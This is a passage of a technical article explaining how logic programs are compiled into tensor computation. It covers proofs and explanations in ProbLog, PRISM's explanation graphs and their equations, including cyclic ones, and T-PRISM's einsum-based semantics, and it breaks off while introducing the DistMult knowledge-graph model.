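# Logic Programs Compiled to Tensor Computation, and the Proofs They Leave Behind

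## Logic programs, proofs and tensors

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer can derive conclusions. A neural network instead does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are right. Several research systems combine the two by searching a logic program for ways to prove a conclusion, then turning the proofs into the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use. A graphics processor (GPU) can then do the arithmetic quickly, and training can adjust the numbers in it.

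Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024), in *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, trace the idea of putting numbers into logic programs to frameworks that Poole and Sato introduced in the early 1990s. Tensor software has since allowed such programs to run at larger scale, and has brought hope that they will be more transparent than neural networks, which usually give answers without reasons. A system that reaches its answer through proofs leaves behind those proofs, in named facts and rules that a person can read.

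### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Here is a complete logic program about routes between three places.

```
0.9 :: edge(a,b).
0.8 :: edge(b,c).
0.5 :: edge(a,c).

path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y).               % direct rule
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Z), path(Z,Y).    % step rule
```

This example is a shortened version of the one Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) use in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* to explain ProbLog, a language for querying large biological networks. The number in front of each fact is its weight, explained below.

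The words `edge` and `path` are predicates, or names of relations. A predicate with its arguments is an atom. Lowercase letters stand for particular places, and capital letters are variables, which can stand for any place. An atom with no variables, such as `edge(a,b)`, is a ground atom. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Under the direct rule, there is a path from X to Y if an edge runs from X to Y. Under the step rule, there is also a path from X to Y if an edge runs from X to some place Z and a path runs from Z to Y. The step rule is recursive because `path` appears on both sides, so the two rules cover routes of any length.

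Forward chaining is one way to run the program. It applies the rules to the known facts, adds the results to those facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the first round, the direct rule turns the three edges into `path(a,b)`, `path(b,c)` and `path(a,c)`. In the second, the step rule combines `edge(a,b)` with `path(b,c)` to yield `path(a,c)`, which is already known, so the process stops. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, calls the result the fixpoint of the program.

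The result contains three edges and three paths, six of the eighteen ground atoms possible with two predicates and three places. These six are the program's least model, meaning everything that the facts and rules force to be true. A model is any set of ground atoms that contains the facts and obeys the rules. All eighteen atoms also form a model, but it includes routes such as `path(c,a)` that nothing in the program supports. A program built only from facts and plain if-then rules always has exactly one least model, which is the intersection of all its models. This theorem appears in lecture notes from Imperial College London.

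Forward chaining derived `path(a,c)` twice, but the least model contains it only once. The model lists the true atoms without recording how many derivations each one has or what they are, so explaining why an atom is true requires more information.

Backward chaining starts from the other end, with a question. The system keeps a list of atoms still to prove, which at first holds only the query. At each step it takes the first atom on the list, finds a fact or a rule whose left-hand side matches it, fills in the variables, and replaces the atom by whatever the rule requires. The proof is complete when the list is empty. For `path(a,c)`, one run looks like this:

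```
path(a,c)
edge(a,Z), path(Z,c)     by the step rule
path(b,c)                by the fact edge(a,b), so Z = b
edge(b,c)                by the direct rule
(nothing left)           by the fact edge(b,c)
```

Where several rules or facts match, the search branches, and each branch can succeed or fail separately. Prolog, the standard logic programming language, works backward in this way. Datalog is a simpler related language developed for databases, and its implementations mostly work forward. Working backward or forward does not change which atoms come out true. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026) recall in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* that the meaning of a Datalog program can be defined by its models, by repeated rule application or by proofs. The three definitions agree, but they differ in how much of the derivation remains visible afterwards.

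### Two proofs of one conclusion

A proof, for present purposes, is a tree. The conclusion sits at the root, basic facts sit at the leaves, and every branching in between is one application of a rule with its variables filled in. `path(a,c)` has two. The direct proof is short:

```
path(a,c)            direct rule, X = a, Y = c
    edge(a,c)        fact, weight 0.5
```

The proof through b has one more layer:

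```
path(a,c)            step rule, X = a, Z = b, Y = c
    edge(a,b)        fact, weight 0.9
    path(b,c)        direct rule, X = b, Y = c
        edge(b,c)    fact, weight 0.8
```

There is no third proof. Applying the step rule to the edge from a to c would require a path from c to c, which doesn't exist because no edge leaves c. The route through b can't be lengthened for the same reason.

An explanation is smaller than a proof. It is the set of basic facts that a proof relies on: `edge(a,c)` alone for the direct proof, `edge(a,b)` and `edge(b,c)` for the proof through b. The intermediate conclusion `path(b,c)` has gone, and so has the record of which rule did what. Much of the literature blurs the distinction (Kimmig and colleagues use the two words as synonyms), and in the route program little hangs on it, since each proof has its own explanation. But suppose a programmer adds a rule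 that extends a path at its far end:

```
path(X,Y) :- path(X,Z), edge(Z,Y).
```

Now `path(a,c)` has two proofs that use the same two edges, so both proofs have the same explanation. A reader who has only the explanation knows which facts the conclusion depends on, but has to go back to the rules to see how it follows from them.

The two notions differ more when the graph has loops. If the original rules are restored and an edge is added from b to a, a path can go from a to b and back any number of times before reaching c, and each extra lap gives a new, longer proof. There are infinitely many proofs, but their leaves form only four different sets of facts, because going round ten times uses the same edges as going round once. Two of these sets are the explanations already listed, and the other two include the unnecessary detour. Kimmig and colleagues exclude detours by requiring an explanation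 to be minimal, so that no fact in it is superfluous. Calautti and colleagues start from a looser definition that allows detours, then consider a stricter kind of proof in which an atom must have the same derivation wherever it occurs in the tree. A proof with a detour breaks that condition because it proves `path(a,c)` once using the loop and again, further down the tree, without it.

Even without loops, the number of proofs grows fast. In the six-edge graph of Kimmig and colleagues, one query has four proofs, and they report that a network with a few dozen edges can easily have a million paths between two nodes. A million proofs are hard to read, however clear each one is, and much of the engineering in this field deals with storing, merging or discarding them.

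### What the weights are for

The least model and the proofs do not depend on the weights. In ProbLog, a weight is the probability that a fact is true, independently of the others. This is like tossing a biased coin for each edge and keeping only the edges that come up heads. Three edges give eight possible programs, each with its own least model. `path(a,c)` is in the least models of five programs: the four that keep the edge from a to c, and the one that drops it but keeps the other two. *Parameter Learning of Logic Programs for Symbolic-statistical Modeling* (Sato and Kameya, 2011) also puts the uncertainty entirely in the facts. Its rules always hold because they represent laws, such as the law that a person with blood type genes a and b has blood type AB. Other systems treat weights as strengths or as scores with no probabilistic interpretation.

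To compute a number for `path(a,c)`, a system needs an operation for "and", which combines the weights of facts that a proof uses together, and an operation for "or", which combines alternative proofs. The operation for "and" is usually multiplication. There are several candidates for "or", so different systems will assign `path(a,c)` different numbers from the same two proofs.

Derkinderen and colleagues show the effect on a small program about wet grass. The grass is wet if it rained or if the sprinkler ran, and it rained if the day was cloudy and humid. The weights are 0.25 for cloudy, 0.8 for humid and 0.5 for the sprinkler. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false facts that make the grass wet gives 0.6, the probability that the grass is wet. Keeping only the most probable of those combinations gives 0.3, the probability of the most likely single scenario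 in which the grass is wet. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees a proof with one of them beside it cannot tell from the proof which probability it is.

### Tensors, einsum and embeddings

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. Domingos gives the example of a video, which needs four: the frame, the two coordinates of a pixel, and the colour channel.

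The operation that matters most here is einsum, short for Einstein summation: multiply tensors entry by entry and sum over chosen shared indices. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case. Take two matrices with two rows and two columns each:

```
A = | 1  2 |      B = | 5  6 |
    | 3  4 |          | 7  8 |

C[i,k] = sum over j of A[i,j] × B[j,k]

C[1,1] = 1×5 + 2×7 = 19      C[1,2] = 1×6 + 2×8 = 22
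C[2,1] = 3×5 + 4×7 = 43      C[2,2] = 3×6 + 4×8 = 50
```

The index j appears in both A and B, and summing over all its values removes it from the result. Einstein proposed in 1916 to leave out the summation sign, since the repeated index already identifies the sum. *It's All Just Vectorization* (2026) traces the idea into code, where its most common form is a function that Wiebe added to the Python library NumPy in 2011. A programmer writes the product above as `ij,jk->ik`, and the function sums over every index that appears only to the left of the arrow. According to *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026), physicists had used the notation for over a century and machine learning researchers for over a decade before work on formalizing it began in earnest.

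The index j is like the variable Z in the step rule, which appears in both conditions, must take the same value in each, and does not appear in the conclusion. Domingos bases a programming language on the claim that rules and einsums are essentially the same operation.

Tensors also hold embeddings, which are learned vectors that each stand for an object or a relation. Kojima and Sato (2019), in *A tensorized logic programming language for large-scale data*, gave a vector of 256 numbers to each of the 14,951 entities in a collection of facts. Anyone who knows the predicate can read the atom `edge(a,b)`, but the individual numbers in an entity's vector have no assigned meaning. Their values come from training, which adjusts them together to improve the predictions.

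The training method, gradient descent, needs a computation whose result changes smoothly with its adjustable numbers, and a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the result is. Software can then compute the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number and shift that number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

### Search and arithmetic

In most of these systems, symbolic search determines which sums and products to compute, and tensor software computes them. For `path(a,c)`, the search establishes that 0.9 and 0.8 belong together in a product, that 0.5 is a separate alternative, and that trying to travel from c to c contributes nothing. In T-PRISM, a language built by Kojima and Sato, Prolog handles the logic, including all the recursion, and records the proofs in an explanation graph, which stores shared parts once. The system translates that graph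 into tensor equations, and Google's TensorFlow library evaluates them and computes the slopes for training. Some systems let a neural network supply the weights of the facts, and some turn rules directly into matrix operations without ever listing the proofs.

Kojima and Sato describe the logical half of their language as interpretable. Domingos goes further and calls reasoning with embeddings in his language "highly transparent", because a user can extract the intermediate tensors at any point. The route program gives some reason to be careful with such words. A reader of the proof through b can confirm that both edges are in the program and that the rules fit together as the tree shows. But the proof doesn't show whether a person measured the weight 0.9 or gradient descent produced it. If a person measured it, the reader can ask how, whereas a learned weight may have no statement behind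 it to examine.

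## How a program becomes an explanation graph

The explanation graphs in T-PRISM come from an older language, PRISM. *A brief guide to PRISM* (Sato and Kameya, 2011) dates the language to 1997 and counts it among the first logic-based languages that could learn their probabilities from data. It is separate from the tool of the same name for verifying probabilistic systems. PRISM is Prolog with one main addition, a built-in atom for making a random choice, and it uses neither tensors nor neural networks.

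### Random choices in Prolog

That atom is `msw(i,v)`, short for multi-valued switch. *A Logic-based Approach to Generatively Defined Discriminative Modeling* (2014) compares it to rolling a die named i and getting the outcome v. The programmer lists each die's outcomes. Their probabilities add up to one and are either set by the programmer or learned in training. Any number of ProbLog's facts can be true together, whereas a PRISM die has exactly one outcome per roll.

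In a small example, a random walk starts at a and goes to b with probability 0.6 or to c with probability 0.4. From b, it goes to c with probability 0.7 or stops with probability 0.3. The goal is to find the probability that the walk reaches c.

```
values(a, [b,c]).
values(b, [c,stop]).
:- set_sw(a, [0.6,0.4]).
:- set_sw(b, [0.7,0.3]).

reach(c).
reach(a) :- msw(a,Y), reach(Y).
reach(b) :- msw(b,Y), reach(Y).
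```

The first four lines define the two dice. `reach(X)` means that a walker at X gets to c. A walker at c is already there, and a walker at a or b gets there if `reach(Y)` is true for the next place Y. No rule covers `reach(stop)`, so that atom is false.

The meaning of a probability in PRISM comes from the distribution semantics, which Sato introduced in 1995. It works like the coin tosses for the route program, with dice in place of coins: the probability of an atom is the total probability of all the combined outcomes that put it in the least model. The walk has two dice and four combined outcomes:

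| Roll at a | Roll at b | Probability | `reach(a)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | c | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | true |
| b | stop | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | false |
| c | c | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | true |
| c | stop | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | true |

The three rows in which `reach(a)` is true add up to 0.82.

A program can also involve infinitely many rolls, such as one for each word of a text of unlimited length. For this case, Sato and Kameya specify a joint distribution over the first n facts for every n. They require these distributions to agree, meaning that summing out the last fact from the distribution over n + 1 facts gives the distribution over n. A standard theorem of probability then yields a single measure over all the facts.

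Listing every combination of rolls is practical only for small programs, so PRISM works from proofs. The basic facts in a PRISM explanation are `msw` atoms. `reach(a)` has two explanations: `msw(a,c)`, with probability 0.4, and `msw(a,b)` together with `msw(b,c)`, with probability 0.42. Their probabilities also add up to 0.82. The explanation `msw(a,c)` covers the last two rows of the table because a walker who goes straight to c never rolls at b.

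### Recording each success

*Infinite probability computation by cyclic explanation graphs* (Sato and Meyer, 2013) divides PRISM's computation into three steps. PRISM first uses tabling to search for all proofs of the query. It then builds an explanation graph from the records of that search. Finally, it converts the graph into equations and solves them.

To find a second proof, plain Prolog returns to the last point where it had a choice and tries another option, discarding everything it proved after that point. It may therefore prove the same sub-question repeatedly, and the search time can grow exponentially. Tabling avoids this repetition by creating a table entry the first time a sub-question comes up and storing the answers there. Later calls to the same sub-question read the answers from the table.

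A table of answers alone would not say how each answer came about, which is what an explanation needs. PRISM therefore rewrites the program before the search so that every successful use of a rule leaves a record. The rule for a becomes roughly this (the storage command has a shorter name here than in the original):

```
reach(a) :- get_values(a,Vs), member(Y,Vs), reach(Y),
            store(reach(a), [reach(Y)], [msw(a,Y)]).
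```

In place of the random choice, `get_values` fetches the list of possible outcomes and `member` tries each in turn, so the search covers every outcome, whereas a simulation would sample one. The `store` command comes last, so it runs only if everything before it has succeeded. It saves the conclusion, the sub-questions it depended on and the roll it used.

For the walk, the search starts at `reach(a)` and tries Y = b. That leads to `reach(b)`, where Y = c succeeds and leaves a record, while Y = stop fails and leaves none. Back at a, the outcome b now succeeds, and so does c. The search ends with three records:

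```
reach(b)  ⇐  reach(c) ∧ msw(b,c)
reach(a)  ⇐  reach(b) ∧ msw(a,b)
reach(a)  ⇐  reach(c) ∧ msw(a,c)
```

PRISM then groups the records by conclusion. Each conclusion H gets one defining formula, H ⇔ α1 ∨ ... ∨ αM, in which every αi is one recorded way of proving H: a conjunction of sub-questions and `msw` atoms. The one-way arrow has become "if and only if" because the search was exhaustive, so the recorded ways are all the ways there are. The set of these formulas is the explanation graph:

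```
reach(a)  ⇔  (reach(b) ∧ msw(a,b)) ∨ (reach(c) ∧ msw(a,c))
reach(b)  ⇔  reach(c) ∧ msw(b,c)
reach(c)     (true without any roll)
```

It counts as a graph because each formula points to others. Both `reach(a)` and `reach(b)` point to the single entry for `reach(c)`.

The graph keeps the intermediate conclusions, which a bare list of explanations would not, but it omits other parts of the reasoning. It leaves out failed branches, so a reader can only infer the 0.3 chance of stopping at b by subtracting 0.7 from one. It also leaves out conditions that involve no randomness. If the rule for a required the place Y to be open to visitors, and `open` were a plain fact, the search would check it, but the graph would list only `reach(Y)` and the roll. A reader would have to go back to the program to find out whether the system had checked that Y was open.

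Efficiency partly determines which intermediate conclusions appear in the graph. By default, PRISM tables every predicate that depends on a random choice, which Sato and Meyer found can make graphs needlessly large. A programmer can instead restrict tabling to a few named predicates. Predicates that are not tabled get no defining formulas of their own, so running the same rules with different tabling declarations gives the same probability but a different graph.

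### Why the graph stays small

Sato and Kameya explain the saving with a program of five rules: f follows from a and g, or from b and g; g follows from c, or from d and h; and h follows from m. Written out in full, f has four explanations, and summing their probabilities takes six multiplications and three additions:

```
P(f) = ac + adm + bc + bdm
```

(Each letter on the right stands for the probability of that fact.) Every explanation contains one of the two ways of proving g, and the full list writes out both of them twice. If the system computes g once and reuses it, three multiplications and two additions are enough:

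```
g    = c + dm
P(f) = ag + bg
```

This is the distributive law, and it saves little on five rules. The saving becomes exponential when there are choices at every level, because each level multiplies the number of explanations but only adds to the number of distinct sub-questions.

Hidden Markov models are the standard example. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a random letter in each. An explanation for a string of letters is one possible run of the model that produces it, specifying the starting state, each move and the letter emitted at each step. With N states and a string of length L, the number of explanations grows like N to the power L. But the ways the model can emit the rest of the string from state s at time t do not depend on how it reached s, so all paths through s at time t share one entry in the table.

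Sato and Kameya print the table for a model with two states and the string a, b, a. The table has 16 alternatives and the string has 16 explanations, so sharing does not reduce the count, although the individual entries are shorter. For a string of 20 letters, the same program has 2,097,152 explanations, but its graph has 84 alternatives.

Probabilistic grammars work in a similar way. Their rules expand a category, such as a sentence, into smaller categories or words, and each rule has a probability. Each explanation corresponds to one parse of the sentence. Sato and Meyer used a grammar of 861 rules with 10,995 Japanese sentences, which averaged about ten words and 958 parses each. Parses share the sub-question of whether a given category can cover the words from one position to another, so the graph grows only in proportion to N³L³ for N categories and L words.

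Researchers had long used special algorithms for both kinds of model, Baum-Welch for hidden Markov models and Inside-Outside for grammars. The running time of PRISM's general method grows at the same rate as theirs, although the programmer writes only the model's rules.

The saving depends on sub-questions recurring in exactly the same form. If the hidden Markov program carried a list of the states visited so far, two paths into the same state would lead to different sub-questions, and there would be nothing to share. So the size of the graph depends on how the program is written as well as on the problem.

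### From formulas to equations

The conversion to numbers replaces "or" by addition and "and" by multiplication:

```
P(H)   =  P(α1) + ... + P(αM)
P(αi)  =  P(C1) × ... × P(Cm) × P(msw1) × ... × P(mswn)
```

Here C1 to Cm are the sub-questions in αi, and the `msw` atoms are its rolls. For the walk this gives

```
P(reach(c)) = 1
P(reach(b)) = 0.7 × P(reach(c)) = 0.7
P(reach(a)) = 0.4 × P(reach(c)) + 0.6 × P(reach(b)) = 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82
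```

Since no formula here refers back to itself, even indirectly, the system can start with the entries that depend on nothing else and work up to the query. It visits each part of the graph once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

Addition and multiplication give the right answer only under two conditions. *Viterbi training in PRISM* (Sato and Kubota, 2013) states them for explanations and carries them over to the graph. The exclusiveness condition requires that two alternatives for the same conclusion can never be true together. The independence condition requires that the parts of one alternative do not affect one another's probabilities.

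Sato and Kameya give a small program that violates both conditions. It has one roll, m, and two rules for g. One rule requires m and m, and the other requires only m. So g is true exactly when m is, but if m has probability 0.5, the equation gives g a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75.

In the blood type program from the same work, the conditions hold for natural reasons. A person has blood type A if they inherit a from both parents, a from the father and o from the mother, or o from the father and a from the mother. If θa and θo are the probabilities of inheriting a and o from a parent, the probability of type A is θa² + 2θaθo. The sum is correct because a person inherits exactly one gene from each parent, so no two of these combinations can occur in the same person. The products are correct because the genes inherited from the two parents are independent in the model.

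The route program violates the exclusiveness condition because all three edges can be present at once. Its query `path(a,c)` has two explanations, the direct edge with probability 0.5 and the route through b with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding them gives 1.22, which cannot be a probability. The error is obvious here only because the edge probabilities are high. If each were 0.5, the sum would be a plausible 0.75, but the correct value would be 0.625.

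Making the alternatives exclusive corrects the sum: either the direct edge is there, or it is missing and the route through b is there. That gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.86. This takes little work for two explanations, but Sato and Kameya note that the work grows exponentially with the number of random atoms, so PRISM assumes exclusiveness and leaves it to the programmer to ensure it. Other systems accept overlapping proofs and do extra work to get exact probabilities. One of them, PITA, has a faster version for programs that meet PRISM's two conditions, described in its documentation, *cplint pita* (2011).

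Sato and Kameya advise programmers to write the program as a process that makes one random decision after another and ends in a single observable result. Different results must then differ in at least one decision, so exclusiveness follows. This also explains why the two examples differ. The route program describes a random map on which two routes can be open at once, while the random walk describes one traveller who takes only one route.

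Independence requires less work from the programmer, because PRISM treats every occurrence of an `msw` atom in a proof as a new roll. This guarantees that multiplying the probabilities is correct for the model as PRISM interprets it, but the programmer may have intended a different model, and the proof would look the same to a reader either way. The convention suits a walker who rolls again on returning to `a`. But a road that was closed in the morning may well still be closed in the afternoon, and a program that uses the same `msw` atom for both times would give it a new chance of being open.

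Training uses the same graph. PRISM searches once for each observation, then passes over the stored graph twice in every round of learning. The upward pass computes the probabilities as before. The downward pass computes how much the probability of the query would change with the probability of each entry. In the walk, this slope is 0.6 for `reach(b)`, because the walker goes to b with probability 0.6. From the two passes, PRISM computes the expected number of times each outcome of each die occurred, given the observations. For instance, about 51% (0.42/0.82) of the walks that reach c go through b. PRISM then sets each die's probabilities in proportion to these expected counts.

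### Walks that return

Suppose the walker can now also return from b to a. At b, it goes to c with probability 0.7 as before, returns to a with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. Only the die at b changes in the program, but the search changes more because proving `reach(a)` may now require `reach(b)`, which may require `reach(a)`.

Plain Prolog can run around this loop forever. The tabling method in PRISM gets out of it by searching in rounds, which Sato and Meyer trace on a small grammar. Applied to the walk, the method goes as follows. In the first round, the search meets `reach(a)` for the second time, finds no answer in the table yet, and drops that branch. It still proves `reach(b)` and `reach(a)` through c. In the second round, the branch that failed finds `reach(a)` in the table and succeeds, which adds the record `reach(b) ⇐ reach(a) ∧ msw(b,a)`. The third round turns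 up nothing new, and the search stops. The explanation graph now contains a cycle:

```
reach(a)  ⇔  (reach(b) ∧ msw(a,b)) ∨ (reach(c) ∧ msw(a,c))
reach(b)  ⇔  (reach(c) ∧ msw(b,c)) ∨ (reach(a) ∧ msw(b,a))
reach(c)     (true without any roll)
```

By default PRISM treats such a cycle as an error, and the user has to switch the check off.

This finite graph stands for infinitely many explanations. In the route program, a second lap added no new explanation. A walker's second lap uses new rolls, so every number of laps is a separate explanation with its own probability. One lap from a to b and back has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the total is

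```
0.82 × (1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + 0.12³ + ...) = 0.82 / 0.88 ≈ 0.932
```

The equations give the same result without any infinite sum. Write A for P(reach(a)) and B for P(reach(b)):

```
A = 0.4 + 0.6 B
B = 0.7 + 0.2 A
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A = 0.82 + 0.12 A, so A = 0.82/0.88 ≈ 0.932, and B ≈ 0.886. Being able to go back raises the walker's chance from 0.82 to about 0.932, because two thirds of the old chance of stopping at b is now a chance to try again.

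Researchers have disagreed about whether the distribution semantics covers such cases. Riguzzi and Swift (2011), in *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics*, hold that the semantics is well-defined for programs with function symbols, which can build ever larger terms, only if a query has finitely many explanations and each is finite. Sato and Kameya present their construction as applying to any program of facts and if-then rules. They also require finitely many explanations, but as a condition for computing the sum.

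Sato and Meyer's contribution is a proof that the equations always have a solution, cyclic or not, and that repeated substitution leads to it. Set every unknown to zero, put these values into the right-hand sides to get new values, and repeat. For the walk, with P(reach(c)) already fixed at 1, the first rounds look like this:

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
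| 3 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.918 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.884 |

After round k, A is the probability of reaching c in at most k steps.

The values never fall from one round to the next, because the first round cannot go below zero and the right-hand sides contain only sums and products of non-negative numbers, so larger inputs never give smaller results. The proof that the values also never exceed one needs a version of exclusiveness in which the alternatives for each conclusion begin with different outcomes of the same roll. The probabilities of those outcomes add up to at most one, and each is multiplied by something that is itself at most one. Since the values never fall and never exceed one, they must converge. Because the right-hand sides are continuous, the limit satisfies the equations, which makes it a fixed point.

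It is also the least fixed point. Any other non-negative solution is at least as large as the zeros of round 0, and substitution preserves the order, so that solution is also at least as large as the values in every later round and their limit. The argument parallels forward chaining, except that the system starts from zero probability and adds only what finite proofs contribute.

### Where cycles become hard

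The equations for the walk are linear because each unknown is multiplied only by a constant, so a computer can solve them directly. They can be written as X = MX + Y, where X is the column of unknowns, M the matrix of coefficients and Y the column of constants. The solution is X = (I − M)⁻¹Y, where I is the identity matrix. Sato and Meyer first sort the graph into groups of conclusions that depend on one another in a circle. They then solve the groups from the bottom up, treating the results of lower groups as constants. The time to solve a system of equations grows with the cube of the number of unknowns.

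Sato and Meyer's main application is computing the probability that a sentence begins with a given string of words. In one grammar, the symbol s becomes two copies of itself with probability 0.4, the word "a" with probability 0.3 and the word "b" with probability 0.3. The probability that the whole sentence is "a" is 0.3. The probability Z that a sentence begins with "a" is a sum over infinitely many sentences, but solving the single equation Z = 0.3 + 0.4 Z gives 0.5. Sato and Meyer prove that for grammars that meet a few mild assumptions, computing such probabilities always leads to linear equations with exactly one solution.

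They also applied the method to guessing a person's plan from the actions seen so far. In their artificial example, the most likely plan after the actions "play, clean" is studying, because the grammar allows a student to do both before starting to study.

Linear equations can still take a long time to solve when the graph is large. For the Japanese sentences, computing the probability of a sentence's beginning took 12.3 milliseconds on average with the ordinary grammar. A left-corner grammar, which assigns probabilities to the steps of a bottom-up parser, needed more than 20,000 declarations of random choices for the same language, and the average rose to 5.9 seconds. Sato and Meyer also checked a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader at random, and the computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of identities the computers could choose from.

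The harder mathematical problem arises when an alternative multiplies two unknowns from the same cycle. Sato and Kameya mention a grammar in which s becomes the word "a" with probability p or two copies of s with probability q, and in which the process may go on forever. Let x be the probability that it ends. It ends if s becomes a word, or if s splits and both copies end, so

```
x = p + q x²
```

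With p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, this equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The correct one is the smaller, 2/3. This agrees with the formula Sato and Kameya cite, which gives the probability of an endless derivation as 1 − p/q = 1/3. Repeated substitution from zero approaches 2/3 from below. But matrix inversion no longer applies, and the version of PRISM that Sato and Meyer describe returned an error message for such equations. Sato and Meyer left a solver to future work, noting that one is already needed for a practical question about grammars: how likely a string is to occur in the middle of a sentence.

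The extra solution also makes a result harder to check by hand. For the walk, a reader can confirm the answer by substituting 0.932 and 0.886 into the two equations and seeing that they balance up to rounding, because the equations have only one solution. For the grammar, substitution can't confirm the answer, because the wrong value x = 1 also satisfies the equation exactly.

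## How an explanation graph becomes tensor equations

Each value in PRISM's equations is a single probability. T-PRISM keeps the search and the explanation graph but lets each basic fact stand for an array, with any real numbers as entries. Kojima and Sato call this way of giving values to a program's atoms the tensorized semantics. It does not require the alternatives for a conclusion to be mutually exclusive, and its results need not be probabilities.

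### Tensor atoms and indices

T-PRISM programs have tensor atoms such as `tensor(x,[i,j])` where PRISM programs have `msw` atoms. The first argument names an array and the second lists its indices, so this atom stands for a matrix with entries X[i,j]. An array with one index is a vector, and an array with an empty index list is a single number. The programmer uses `index_list` to declare which indices an array can have and `set_index_range` to set how many values each index takes. If i has 20 values and j has 30, X holds 600 numbers.

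Formally, a T-PRISM program has five parts: a set of tensor atoms, a set of rules, and three functions that give each tensor atom its array, each tensor atom its indices, and each index its range. Rules can use tensor atoms as conditions but not as conclusions, so the arrays enter a proof only at its leaves, as rolls do in PRISM.

An index does the same job as a shared variable in a rule, but T-PRISM handles the two differently. A lowercase `i` is a constant in Prolog, so the search does not substitute values for it. It passes unchanged into the explanation graph, and the tensor library later loops over its values. For a variable such as `Z` in the route program's step rule, Prolog tries the possible places one at a time, and each place that succeeds becomes a separate alternative in the graph. A sum over 256 values can therefore take 256 alternatives when written with `Z`, but only one when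 written with `i`. Kojima and Sato attribute T-PRISM's speed advantage over PRISM to this saving. In Domingos's proposed language, every logical variable becomes an index, whereas in T-PRISM the programmer chooses which variables to write as indices.

### Sums, einsums and operators

The search produces the same kind of formula as in PRISM, with a conclusion H on one side and its recorded alternatives W1 to WL on the other. If q(A) is the array that belongs to the atom A, two rules turn these formulas into tensor equations:

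```
q(H)  =  q(W1) + ... + q(WL)
q(W)  =  einsum(q(B1), ..., q(BM))     for W = B1 ∧ ... ∧ BM
```

Disjunction becomes addition, and conjunction becomes einsum. The einsum sums over every index that occurs more than once in the conjunction and keeps the others as the indices of the result. If none of the atoms has an index, the einsum is ordinary multiplication, as in PRISM. An atom that Prolog can prove without any tensors has the value 1, so it leaves the product unchanged.

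Addition works only if all the alternatives for a conclusion have the same indices, and Kojima and Sato assume they do. If one rule yields a vector and another rule for the same conclusion yields a single number, the tensor equation is invalid even though the program still makes sense as logic.

Sums and products are not enough for neural networks, which also need nonlinear functions between their layers. T-PRISM provides these through a third built-in atom, `operator(f)`. When it occurs in a conjunction, the system first computes the einsum of the other atoms and then applies f to the result. If there are several operators, the last one in the rule acts first:

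```
B ⇔ operator(f) ∧ operator(g) ∧ A      gives   q(B) = f(g(q(A)))
B ⇔ operator(g) ∧ operator(f) ∧ A      gives   q(B) = g(f(q(A)))
```

Suppose f squares a number, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and q(A) is −3. The first line gives 0 and the second gives 9. The two lines are logically equivalent because the order of conditions in a conjunction doesn't affect its truth. A reader who checks only a rule's logic could therefore miss a swap that changes the predictions.

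### From Prolog to TensorFlow

The route program needs only single numbers, so its tensor atoms have empty index lists. Its two rules stay the same. Leaving out the declarations, only the three facts change:

```
edge(a,b) :- tensor(w(a,b),[]).        % 0.9
edge(b,c) :- tensor(w(b,c),[]).        % 0.8
edge(a,c) :- tensor(w(a,c),[]).        % 0.5
```

For the query `path(a,c)`, Prolog runs a tabled search, finds the two proofs and records them in the explanation graph:

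```
path(a,c)  ⇔  edge(a,c) ∨ (edge(a,b) ∧ path(b,c))
path(b,c)  ⇔  edge(b,c)
```

(Each edge also has a formula that points to its tensor atom.) The recursion ends here, because the graph contains only particular places and `path(b,c)` does not depend on any other path. T-PRISM then writes out the tensor equations, and TensorFlow evaluates them:

```
q(path(b,c))  =  w(b,c)  =  0.8
q(path(a,c))  =  w(a,c) + w(a,b) × q(path(b,c))
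              =  0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8  =  1.22
```

T-PRISM defines the value of an "or" as a sum, so 1.22 is correct here, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The score adds up the weights of the proofs. If all three weights were 1, the score would be 2, the number of proofs. A high score can come from one strong proof or many weak ones, and it doesn't give the chance that a route exists.

For training, T-PRISM computes a loss for each query and sums it over the data. The programmer can choose a built-in loss or write one in Python. Kojima and Sato give the example of −log q(G) for a query G, the usual choice when q(G) is the probability of what was observed. This loss is never negative when q(G) is at most one. But a score of 1.22 gives a loss of about −0.2, and training could keep lowering it by increasing the weights. The choice of loss therefore depends on whether the program's values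 are probabilities, which the rules don't determine.

TensorFlow also computes the slope of the score with respect to each weight. The score of `path(a,c)` rises by 1 per unit increase in w(a,c), by 0.8 per unit increase in w(a,b) and by 0.9 per unit increase in w(b,c). PRISM's downward pass computes the same kind of slope for probabilities. An edge that appears in no proof of the query has a slope of zero, so training on that query does not change its weight.

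### A knowledge graph in one rule

Kojima and Sato demonstrate the language on knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as Paris, capital of, France. These collections have gaps, and the task of link prediction is to guess the missing facts. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, introduced the model that the demonstration uses, called DistMult. It gives every entity and every relation a vector with N entries and computes a score for each triple:

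```
f(s,r,o)  =  s1×r1×o1 + s2×r2×o2 + ... + sN×rN×oN
```

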